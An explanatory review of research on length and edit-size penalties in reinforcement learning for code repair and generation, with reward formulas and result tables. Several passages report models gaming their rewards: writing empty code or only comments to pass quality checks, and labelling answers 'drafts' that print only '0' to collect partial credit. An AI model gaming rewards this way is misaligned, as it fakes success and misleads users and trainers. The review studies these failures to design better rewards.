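Training compares each repair's reward with the average for its group. Suppose a group contains four repairs of one program: a minimal fix, a passing repair with an excess of 0.1, a passing repair with an excess of 0.4, and a failing repair. Their rewards are 0.1, 0, −0.3 and −0.2, and the average is −0.1. The larger passing repair is 0.2 below the average and the failing repair is 0.1 below, so training discourages the larger passing repair twice as strongly as the failing one.

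The reward also changes which gambles pay off. If a repair passes with probability q, its expected reward is

−0.2 + q × (0.3 − e)

A repair with an excess edit of 0.15 must therefore be twice as likely to pass the tests as a minimal one to earn the same expected reward. If the reward depended only on passing tests, any increase in that likelihood would justify the extra changes.

Penalising large edits could teach a model to fail when it can't find a small fix. That risk is low here because every program has a known fix and the reward penalises only edits beyond it. Most real bugs don't have a known fix, but the edit-aware reward in *QiMeng-PRepair* doesn't need one, and it always scores a passing repair above a failing one.

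### Imitation, preference pairs and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of training the same model:

- **Supervised training:** the model imitates the known minimal fix.
- **Filtered supervised training:** the model writes eight repairs, and then imitates the three smallest that pass.
- **DPO:** the smallest passing repair is the chosen answer and the largest passing repair the rejected one.

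They tested the results on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 new kinds. They also used LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, to check whether the model had lost other skills. The model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench before training.

| Training | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new bugs | Excess edit, new bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
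| Filtered supervised | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised training taught the model to undo the bugs it had seen. The model fixed fewer than half of the programs with new kinds of bug, and its tiny excess edit was measured only on the repairs that passed. It also lost nearly half of its score on LiveCodeBench. DPO and reinforcement learning fixed new bugs about equally often, but DPO left almost twice the excess edit and, unlike reinforcement learning, reduced general programming ability. Reinforcement learning had sampled twice as many repairs per program as DPO, but a run with only eight samples still reached a pass@1 of 76.3% and an excess edit of 0.030.

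The table doesn't include the untrained model's results on these bugs. Those appear in a rerun with exactly one bug per program:

| Training | Pass@1 | Excess edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.089 |
| Supervised | 39.0% | −0.001 |
| Filtered supervised | 75.8% | 0.061 |
| DPO | 64.0% | 0.013 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 0.024 |

Reinforcement learning removed nearly three-quarters of the unnecessary editing and barely changed pass@1. DPO cut edits further, but the share of programs it fixed was ten percentage points lower, although it had achieved the highest pass@1 in the main comparison. DPO's effect on correctness seems to depend heavily on the training data.

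Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness alone left an excess edit of 0.189, compared with 0.050 for the full reward. Pass@1 was lower without the penalty, at 73.5% compared with 78.2%. That difference of 19 tasks out of 400 could be chance, but there is no sign that the penalty made repairs less reliable.

A reward based on edit size alone did almost as well, with a pass@1 of 77.5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how they made the bugs, whose correct repairs are very small. Penalising large edits therefore also steers the model towards correct repairs, which makes these tasks a favourable setting for an edit penalty.

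The researchers also tested the trained models on single-method bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. The 4-billion-parameter model's excess edit fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and its pass rate fell from 7.4% to 7.0%. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess edit fell from 0.105 to 0.074, and its pass rate fell from 14.9% to 14.5%. Training also reduced excess edits in a new language and on human-written bugs, but even the larger model left about 85% of those bugs unfixed.

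### Preference pairs that favour the smaller patch

The preference pairs in earlier sections mostly favoured longer answers, but a developer can also build pairs in which the smaller patch is preferred. *Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaPatcher, an early system that used such pairs and was trained on Python programs that people had submitted to programming websites and later corrected. One model uses a failed test and a record of the program's variables as it ran to mark the lines it predicts are faulty, and another model then writes the repair.

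After training the repair model on examples, Dai and colleagues test the repairs it generates and pair correct repairs that make few changes with incorrect ones that make many. They then train the model to prefer the correct repair in each pair, using a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the two repairs, so both can become less probable even as the gap widens. The variant adds a penalty if the correct repair becomes less probable than it was before this training.

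The rejected repair is larger and also wrong, so these pairs don't isolate a preference for small edits. They also had very little effect. Across 1,668 test programs, the share of lines kept from the original rose from 56.78% to 57.18%, and the share of programs repaired fell from 32.07% to 31.95%, a difference of two programs.

Marking the faulty lines made much more difference. With only an ordinary instruction, GPT-4o kept 27.4% of the lines and repaired 62.8% of the programs. When AdaPatcher's small locator model first marked the suspect lines, GPT-4o kept 48.7% and repaired 67.6%. Some over-editing may therefore happen because a model hasn't found the fault, which an edit penalty doesn't directly address.

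Zhu and colleagues tried AdaPatcher's variant of DPO on their own data. They left out its fault locator and used only passing repairs in the preference pairs. On new kinds of bug, the variant reached a pass@1 of 71.8% and an excess edit of 0.064, both worse than the results from reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues improved supervised training by marking which code to keep. Their method, PAFT, aligns each broken program with its corrected version and gives extra weight to the tokens they share, so miscopying code that should stay brings a larger training penalty. It also trains on small edits before large ones. The table shows results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Defects4J, including the average edit size in working repairs.

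| Training | Pass@1 | Average edit, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 143 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 6.1% | 94 |
| AdaPatcher | 5.9% | 112 |
| PAFT without extra weight | 8.3% | 111 |
| PAFT, shared tokens weighted 2 | 10.1% | 81 |
| PAFT, shared tokens weighted 4 | 8.2% | 107 |

Doubling the weight on copying made repairs smaller and more often correct, but quadrupling it lost almost all of that gain. Yang and colleagues think too much weight leaves the model with too little training on the change itself. A preference for keeping code can therefore be too strong even when the training data contains only correct repairs.

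### Multiplying similarity by success

Models also change code because its style differs from their own. *CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah et al., 2026) had five models write their own versions of functions from open-source Rust projects. Each model then made the same requested changes to its own versions and to the other models'. The four models with public weights changed other models' code more than their own in 14 of 16 pairings, though only seven of the differences were statistically significant. In one case, Olmo3 7B made a requested change but also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`.

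Their remedy is a reward that multiplies a score for similarity by a score for success. If an edit changes c characters and l lines, its size is

D = (c + 1) × (l + 1)

The two scores and the reward are then

similarity = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × D of the model's edit / D of the developer's edit)

execution = 0.2 × builds + 0.4 × old tests passed + 0.4 × new tests passed

reward = similarity × execution

"Builds" is 1 if the program compiles and 0 otherwise. The old tests are those the function passed before the edit, and the new tests are those it failed. The term for each set is the share of its tests that the edited function passes.

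Suppose the developer changed 40 characters on two lines, so D is 41 × 3 = 123. A model's edit of the same size that passes everything gets a reward of 1/1.33, or 0.75. If the model changes 200 characters on nine lines and passes everything, D is 2,010, and the similarity and reward are both 0.16. A one-character edit that stops the program from compiling has a similarity of almost 1 but an execution score of 0, so its reward is 0.

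Averaging the execution and similarity scores would give the broken edit about 0.50 and the large working one 0.58, leaving little incentive to get the program right. Multiplying the scores prevents this because a tiny edit can't make up for complete failure. If the execution score halves, the similarity score has to double to keep the reward the same. *BoostAPR* (2026) instead subtracts a capped penalty for large edits from the score for passing tests.

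The product doesn't protect as well against partial success. An unchanged function that still compiles passes all the old tests and none of the new ones, which gives it an execution score of 0.6. Its similarity is almost 1, so its reward is also about 0.6. A completely successful edit scores lower than the unchanged function once its D is about twice the developer's, which happens when it changes about 1.4 times as many characters and 1.4 times as many lines. Zhu and colleagues' reward is also a product, apart from the constant −0.2, but it gives no credit for passing only some tests.

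Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B on 355 tasks with this reward. The trained model returned 19.94% of test functions unchanged, though many of these no longer compiled after the other changes in the project. It also tended to skip small but necessary changes, such as carrying a new type name through a function, but it was less likely to add unrequested code, such as a new type definition that broke the build.

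| Author of the original function | Passing all tests, before → after | Average edit on all tasks, in characters | Average edit where both versions pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 16.9% → 19.1% | 413 → 233 | 93 → 74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.2% → 18.4% | 414 → 201 | 157 → 106 |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 20.0% → 25.3% | 376 → 221 | 94 → 96 |
| Olmo3 7B | 24.1% → 20.3% | 291 → 166 | 106 → 58 |

The success rate on code by Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 12.4% to 20.9%. Zhong and colleagues emphasise that training roughly halved the size of edits, but most of those edits failed their tests. On tasks the model solved both before and after training, its edits to Qwen's functions shrank by a fifth and its edits to GPT-OSS's by a third. Its edits to Olmo3.1's functions shrank on a scale that weights every task equally, but not in characters. The figure for its own functions is based on ten tasks or fewer.

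The experiment shows that this reward can reduce edits without reducing success on most code, but the researchers didn't compare the product with a sum, so we can't tell whether multiplication was the reason.

### How large are patches to real projects?

A patch to a whole project can include more unneeded changes than a repair to one function. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo and colleagues examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects. They compared the total lines added and deleted by each successful patch with the total for the developer's own patch. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developer, and the median system changed 121.78% more. The median increase in branching was 44% greater than the developer's.

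Developers' patches on this benchmark average 13.3 lines, according to *SWE-Touch* (2026), so a patch with 122% more changes would have about 30 lines. Some systems' patches also contained tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. The most extreme system's patches exceeded the developers' by more than 15,000%, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained such tests or scripts. These additions were rare in most other systems, appearing in a median of seven successful patches per system.

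Luo and colleagues compared systems with different designs. The table gives the average number of changed lines relative to the developer's patch.

| Design choice | Extra changed lines |
|---|---|
| Revises its patch repeatedly | +406% |
| Doesn't revise repeatedly | +96% |
| Explicit instruction to keep changes small | +209% |
| Indirect guidance towards small changes | +50% |
| No such instruction | +191% |
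| Sees a fixed window of code | +300% |
| Sees the full repository | +221% |
| Selects code as it works | +106% |
| Sees code organised by its structure | +73% |

The 12 systems that solved the most issues also wrote larger patches than the 12 that solved the fewest (+223% versus +118% on average). Repeated revision may therefore help a system solve more issues but also leave more code behind. However, the systems differ in many ways, and a few enormous patches strongly affect these averages. When a random patch from a system that revises repeatedly is compared with one from a system that doesn't, the first is larger only about 60% of the time.

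The result for explicit instructions seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who found that asking for small changes worked. Their comparison is better evidence about prompting because they gave the same models the same bugs with and without the instruction. The other result may have arisen because developers added the instruction to systems whose patches were already too large.

The number of changed lines may not be the best measure of a reviewer's work. Yang and colleagues showed three annotators pairs of working patches for 50 Java bugs and asked which patch in each pair was more reasonable. On pairs where the measures disagreed, the number of changed lines matched the annotators' choices about as well as chance, while edit distance in characters still matched them closely.

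### Shortening a patch afterwards

For their method, RECAP, Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to shorten the repair systems' patches and left the systems themselves unchanged. This model, the refiner, is based on Qwen3.5-27B. It receives the issue, the relevant code and the finished patch, and writes a shorter version of the patch.

Most of the refiner's training examples started from developers' patches that GPT-5.2 had judged concise. GPT-5.2 inflated each one with unneeded helpers, special cases, comments and rewritten code. It also wrote ten long patches for the same issue from scratch, and the researchers kept the largest. In supervised training, the refiner learned to turn each long patch into the developer's version. Other examples came from AdaPatcher's pairs of correct programs, and from commits that mixed a bug fix with unrelated work. For about a fifth of the developers'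 patches, the right answer was to leave the patch unchanged.

The researchers then built preference pairs for DPO from 411 other concise patches:

1. Make two long versions of the developer's patch, as before.
2. Have the refiner write ten shorter versions of each.
3. Mark a version that is still larger than the developer's patch as rejected.
4. Mark the developer's patch as chosen.

This produced 822 preference pairs. Luo and colleagues tested the refiner on patches from four repair systems, each of which had attempted 500 issues, and compared it with other ways of getting smaller patches.

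| Patches | Issues solved, average | Change across the four systems | Extra changed lines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 325 | – | +242% |
| Refiner before training | 293 | −50 to +6 | +37% |
| Refiner, supervised training only | 276 | −74 to +1 | +15% |
| Refiner, supervised training and DPO | 332 | −4 to +24 | +4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, prompted to refine | 290 | −44 to −29 | +18% |
| AdaPatcher | 254 | −89 to −50 | +106% |
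| PRepair | 244 | −102 to −49 | +156% |
| Atomizer | 132 | −217 to −160 | +294% |

Atomizer, which separates unrelated changes in a commit, lost many solved issues because it often discarded code that the fix needed. AdaPatcher and PRepair had a harder task than the refiner because they had to write a new patch without seeing the one that already worked. Their training data also consisted of single functions. Their losses show that they can't replace a stronger repair system on these issues, but are weak evidence about whether an edit penalty would harm the stronger system. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is a fairer comparison because it received the same information as the refiner, and it still lost at least 29 solved issues per system.

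After supervised training alone, the refiner solved fewer issues than before any training. Luo and colleagues explain that it had learned how to compress a patch but not when compression would break the fix, because none of its training examples showed a patch that had lost a necessary line. DPO then raised the average number solved from 276 to 332, which they attribute to contrasting concise patches with ones that cut too much.

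That explanation doesn't fit the way they built the pairs. The rejected patches were larger than the developer's, so the pairs penalised the refiner for cutting too little, not too much. The fully trained refiner also cut more lines on average, and solved more issues, than the one with supervised training alone. The problem may have been which lines the refiner cut rather than how many. A plausible alternative is that the developers' patches worked and many of the rejected ones didn't, so DPO taught the refiner about correctness as well as size. Luo and colleagues didn't report how many rejected patches passed their tests, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

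The net change in solved issues is also small because gains offset losses. Across the four systems, the refiner broke 93 of 1,300 working patches (about 7%) and fixed 121 failing ones. Luo and colleagues take the recoveries as evidence that unneeded code had prevented some patches from working. This may be true of some, but the refiner also gives a capable model another attempt at the issue. Comparing the refiner with a model that revises patches without shortening them would show how much of the recovery comes from removing code.

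Testing the refined patch and keeping the original if the new one fails can avoid these losses. With this safeguard, the four systems solved 23 to 42 more issues than before, and their patches averaged 18.55% more changed lines than the developer's. But the researchers used the benchmark's tests to choose between the two patches, so each system effectively had two attempts and the better one counted. A programmer working on a new issue often has no test for the correct behaviour.

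### Larger changes and untested behaviour

The models trained with an edit penalty were small, from 4 to 14 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues found that, at every size in that range, the penalty reduced unnecessary edits without hurting pass@1, so its effect doesn't seem limited to the weakest models. But none of these experiments trained a leading model with the penalty. RECAP improves patches from stronger models only by passing them to another model, which adds a step to every repair.

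Most of the bugs were also local. *SWE-Touch* reports that reference patches average 361.0 lines for a selection of tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 730.2 lines for a selection from DeepSWE, two benchmarks of harder software tasks. No one knows the minimal solution to a task of that size. The developer's patch is one workable design, and a penalty for exceeding its length could discourage a better design that needs more changes. It could also teach a model to patch the place where an error appears instead of correcting its cause elsewhere in the project.

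Most of these experiments checked correctness only with tests, so a penalty can remove useful code without lowering a patch's score. For example, a patch can lose the code that handles an empty file and still score the same if no test includes one. A penalty can also prevent errors that the tests would miss, because every unnecessary edit might alter behaviour they don't cover, as a third of the large repairs in Zhu and colleagues' study did. Running the original and shortened patches on additional tests, which neither the training nor the refiner had used, would show which effect is larger.

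## Do length penalties work when a program is written from scratch?

A length penalty can shorten new programs, and in one experiment with image-drawing code, a moderate penalty also improved several measures of quality. There is less evidence for ordinary software. Length is also harder to penalise well in new code than in edits, because a new function has no original to stay close to and usually nobody knows the shortest acceptable version. The penalty then favours less code, and a model can reduce it by leaving out something the user wanted.

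### What should the penalty count?

The three-line function from the first section is already concise, but a penalty could still push a model towards any of these versions:

```python
# Cryptic names
def mean_above(a, b):
    c = [d for d in a if d > b]
    return sum(c) / len(c) if c else None

# Dense expression
def mean_above(values, cutoff): return sum(kept) / len(kept) if (kept := [v for v in values if v > cutoff]) else None

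# Missing check
def mean_above(values, cutoff):
    kept = [v for v in values if v > cutoff]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)

# Does nothing
def mean_above(values, cutoff):
    pass
```

The table compares four ways of measuring the programs' length. A syntax tree is the structure that a parser builds from a program, with a node for each function, assignment, comparison and so on. Tokens here are Python's own units, such as names, operators and brackets. The character counts include spaces but not line breaks.

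| Version | Characters | Tokens | Lines | Syntax-tree nodes | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23-line class | 933 | 134 | 23 | 103 | 3 of 3 |
| Three-line function | 125 | 35 | 3 | 28 | 3 of 3 |
| Cryptic names | 93 | 35 | 3 | 28 | 3 of 3 |
| Dense expression | 117 | 36 | 1 | 27 | 3 of 3 |
| Missing check | 107 | 31 | 3 | 25 | 1 of 3 |
| Does nothing | 39 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 2 of 3 |

A penalty on characters rewards cryptic names, which shorten the code by a quarter without simplifying it. A penalty on lines rewards the dense expression most, although that version has one more token than the original. The number of syntax-tree nodes is the hardest of the four measures to reduce by changing names or layout. But comments don't appear in the tree, and a docstring adds two nodes whether it has ten words or 200, so a penalty on nodes would do little to reduce excessive documentation.

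The number of tokens in a program also depends on how the language model divides up text. *Token Sugar* (2025) replaces common Python patterns with a shorthand that software can convert back exactly. This cuts the number of tokens by 12.9–15.1% but doesn't make the code simpler.

None of the four measures separates necessary checks from unnecessary ones. Whether the reward does so depends on the tests and on how it combines their results with length. *MONA* (2025), a study of how models exploit their rewards over several steps, gave a coding model up to 1 point for the share of tests it passed and subtracted 0.002 points per character. The penalty was typically 0.2 to 1.0 points, so it could cancel the entire reward for passing.

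With that formula and the three tests above, the three-line function scores 0.75 and the version with cryptic names scores 0.81. The empty function scores 0.59 because two of the tests expect `None`, which Python returns by default. Any working program longer than about 205 characters would score less than the empty function. The 23-line class would score −0.87, so a model that could write only the class or the empty function would learn to write the empty function.

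### When less code means fewer faults

Even without a length penalty, a model can learn to write trivial code if the reward measures only an aspect of quality that an empty program satisfies. Kadam found this pattern in a review of 124 studies of training for code quality. The reinforcement learning methods that avoided it combined the quality reward with a reward for correctness.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They gave a program 1 point if automatic checks found no security or maintainability faults. In early experiments with this reward alone, the model learned to write empty code or only comments, which earned the point because there was no working code for the checks to flag.

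They then compared this reward with a reward for the share of tests passed and with a weighted average of the two. The table shows the results on 519 Python problems. The checks included ones for missing type annotations and unreachable code.

| Model | Reward | Passes tests | Passes checks | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Before training | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| 0.5B | Tests only | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
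| 0.5B | Checks only | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.5B | Both | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |
| 7B | Before training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| 7B | Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| 7B | Checks only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| 7B | Both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

When the checks were the only reward, nearly all the 0.5-billion-parameter model's programs had no detected faults, but fewer than one in twenty worked. The 7-billion-parameter model lost only 2.5 points on the tests. Rewarding one aspect of quality therefore doesn't always lead to trivial code, perhaps because a stronger model can pass the checks while still attempting the problem. Compared with training on tests alone, the combined reward didn't reduce correctness on these problems.

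*PurpCode* (2025) ran into the same difficulty when training a model to write secure code. It found that with an all-or-nothing reward, models learn that "generating no code is always 'secure'". It therefore gave the full reward only to answers that contained code, and 0.8 to refusals, since a model should refuse some malicious requests.

In *Improving Small Language Models for Code Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Skopin and Kotelnikov (2026) trained two models of about a billion parameters or fewer on short Python problems. When the only reward was a penalty for warnings from Ruff, a program that checks code style, the models tended to write shorter answers with fewer warnings but no reliable gain in correctness. Combining the penalty with tests reduced this problem and raised pass@1 by up to 13 percentage points.

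Including tests in the reward doesn't help if failing programs can still earn part of it. In *Agnostics* (2025), a model learning to solve contest problems in Lua received 1 point for passing every test and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that printed only "0".

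### A penalty on drawing programs

*IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) tested a length penalty at several strengths on programs written from scratch. Its models take an image and write code that draws it, mostly in SVG, a text format that describes pictures as lines, curves and colours.

They started with OmniSVG-4B, a model that had learned from examples, and trained it with GRPO for 400 steps on 700 images. Each step used eight images and 16 programs per image. The main reward compared the finished drawing with the original image on a scale from −1 to 1, with −1 for a blank or broken drawing. To this they added a length reward:

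length reward = 1 − (max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref)²

total reward = image reward + w × length reward

Here L is the length of the model's program in tokens and L_ref is the length of a reference program for the same image. A program earns the full point if it is at most half as long as the reference, 0.75 points at equal length, and −1.25 at twice the length. The researchers set the weight w to 0, 0.3, 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20.

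A moderate weight shortened the programs and improved several measures of how closely the drawings matched the images. Higher weights shortened the programs further but made the drawings much worse. One possible reason is that the formula can reward a blank drawing more than a perfect one. A blank drawing with almost no code scores −1 for the image and gets the full length reward, for a total of w − 1. A perfect drawing whose code is as long as the reference scores 1 + 0.75w. The blank drawing therefore scores higher once w exceeds 8, as it did in two of the settings.

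Kaduri and colleagues had more success rewarding progress. SVG code can be drawn before it is complete, so they rendered the picture after every drawing command and rewarded the change in its similarity to the original. Commands that made the picture worse were penalised, and those that didn't change it received no reward. Each token received credit for the changes that followed it, reduced by 10% for every token in between, so a change ten tokens later counted for about 35% of its value. This favoured code that improved the picture within a few tokens, and it didn't require a reference program.

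The table gives the average program length and the pixel error of the drawings (lower is better) on two sets of test images.

| Training | Illustrations: tokens | Illustrations: error | Icons: tokens | Icons: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11,300 | 5.11 | 8,400 | 5.80 |
| Reward for final image | 5,700 | 5.08 | 3,600 | 4.12 |
| Reward for progress | 3,500 | 2.27 | 2,800 | 2.20 |
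| Both | 2,500 | 1.17 | 2,100 | 1.23 |

Rewarding both progress and the final image produced better drawings on all six quality measures than any length penalty the researchers tried, although one penalty produced shorter programs. Even rewarding the final image alone, with no reward for brevity, halved the length of programs for illustrations. The original model's programs had a lot of waste to remove because they often repeated commands that added nothing to the picture.

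The waste in these SVG programs resembles redundant lines in ordinary code, but it would be far easier to detect with a reward. An SVG program draws one picture, so comparing that picture with the original checks everything the program is supposed to do. A function has to work for many inputs, and the tests cover only some of them. For example, the check for an empty list in `mean_above` doesn't change the result when the input is 1, 5 and 9, so a reward for progress on that test alone would count the check as waste.

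Half-finished software also rarely produces output that can be scored. A function that has filtered its list but not yet returned anything fails every test that expects a number. The SVG programs were sequences of drawing commands, so the experiment had no equivalent of cryptic variable names or missing error handling. Rewarding progress led to similar gains in TikZ, a language for scientific diagrams, where average length fell from 1,000 tokens with the final-image reward alone to 600 when the researchers added the progress reward. They tested the length penalty only on SVG.

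### Using a reference program

The length reward in *IR4RL* needs a reference program to judge whether a program is too long, but it doesn't discourage programs that are too short. Some other rewards discourage both. *EffiReasonTrans* (2025) trains models to translate code between languages, and gives no length reward to output that is much shorter than the reference or longer than a fixed maximum. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) discourages large differences in length from a reference program and also rewards a syntax tree similar to the reference's, because empty code would otherwise always count as safe.

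Using a reference makes trivial code less attractive, but if the reference is verbose, the model learns to write verbose code. If a developer used the 23-line class as the reference for `mean_above`, a two-sided reward could penalise the three-line function for being too short. The risk is greater if another language model wrote the reference.

### Shorter code in ordinary programming

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ShortCoder*, used examples rather than a length penalty to train a model to write shorter Python, and measured both length and pass@1. They wrote ten rules for shortening code, such as replacing a loop with a list comprehension, changing `x = x + y` to `x += y`, and removing unneeded brackets after `return`. They applied the rules to existing solutions and had GPT-4 write more examples, which gave 828 pairs of original and simplified programs. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B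 on these pairs.

On the 164 problems of HumanEval, a standard set of Python functions, the average answer fell from 197.8 tokens to 162.0, or 18%, while pass@1 rose from 47.4% to 61.2%. But the study had no comparison model trained on the longer versions of the same programs, so the gain in pass@1 may come from extra training on Python problems rather than from brevity.

The token counts are also hard to interpret. The researchers compared their fine-tuned model with the original model when it was prompted for short code. Adding the ten rules to the prompt raised the reported output from 214 tokens to 485, but halved the time per problem. The prompt had grown from 152 tokens to 451, so the output figures probably include it. If so, the original model wrote only about 34 new tokens when given the rules, compared with 48 for the fine-tuned model, and prompting produced the shorter code.

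Four developers rated 50 of the programs for readability. The fine-tuned model's code scored 2.70 for ease of understanding and 2.71 for clarity, compared with 2.70 and 2.72 for code from the original model with the rules in its prompt. This suggests that fine-tuning didn't make the code harder to read, but it doesn't support the researchers' claim that both scores improved significantly.

The rules mostly change how code expresses a step, not whether the step is there. They could shorten the last lines of the 23-line class, but they would leave the class, the input checks and the docstrings. One rule can also change a program's behaviour. Merging `a = 1` and `b = 1` into `a = b = 1` is safe, but doing the same with two empty lists makes both names refer to one list, so adding an item to `a` also adds it to `b`.

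Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, penalised specific faults instead of length. Their automatic analysis looks for unused functions, variables and imports, excessive complexity, security risks and other problems, and weights each by its severity. With W as the total weight of the problems found, the reward is

reward = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × share of tests passed + 0.5 / (1 + W)

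They trained three small models on 200 Python problems and compared each with a version trained without the quality term:

| Model | Tests passed, without → with quality term | Quality score, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.7% → 69.0% | 0.766 → 0.878 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% → 60.9% | 0.859 → 0.894 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 30.5% → 21.7% | 0.791 → 0.864 |

The researchers report that the quality term also made code shorter on average, but they don't say by how much. In 159 blind comparisons of programs written by Qwen models, people preferred the program from the model trained with the quality term 78.6% of the time.

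OLMo's drop in correctness contradicts the paper's conclusion that correctness didn't suffer, and the reward makes such a drop possible. A well-formatted program with no detected problems scores 0.7 even if it fails every test, while a program that passes every test but has one medium-severity problem (W = 2.5) scores only 0.64. A weak model can therefore gain more reward by tidying its code than by making it work.

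The quality term reflects what a maintainer wants better than a line count does, because it can penalise an unused import without penalising a necessary check. But the analysis also flags missing docstrings and type annotations, which encourages the model to add them. In one published example, the model trained with the quality term dropped an unused import but added type hints and a check for empty input.

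Kadam also trained two Gemma 4 models with a reward that combined tests and code analysis. Problems per thousand lines fell by 13.6 and 14.9, but a model can lower that figure by adding clean lines as well as removing faulty ones. On an extended version of HumanEval, one model's pass@1 rose slightly and the other's fell by at least 7.7 points. Neither model's pass@1 changed significantly on contest problems published after the models' training data ended.

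### Shorter answers with the same program

Many developers penalise length when they train models on code, but they usually count the whole response, including the reasoning. *Magistral* (2025), for example, describes a penalty that applies only when a response comes close to the maximum length, so a bloated program in a much shorter response is not penalised.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tested stronger penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to solve coding problems. One has the same form as the edit penalty in *QiMeng-PRepair* but compares a response's length with that of correct responses to the same problem. Suppose correct responses average 7,500 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,500. Removing 50 tokens of unneeded code from an average response lowers the penalty from 0.50 to 0.49 on its scale of 0 to 1, while removing 1,500 tokens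 of reasoning lowers it to 0.27. The model can therefore reduce its penalty much more by shortening its reasoning, but whether that also leads to shorter code has not been measured.

A developer could extract the program from the response and apply the same kind of penalty to it alone. Another method in the study gives shorter correct responses more weight but still reinforces every correct one. Used on code, it would reinforce the three-line function more than the 23-line class, but it would never reinforce a failing program more than the class.
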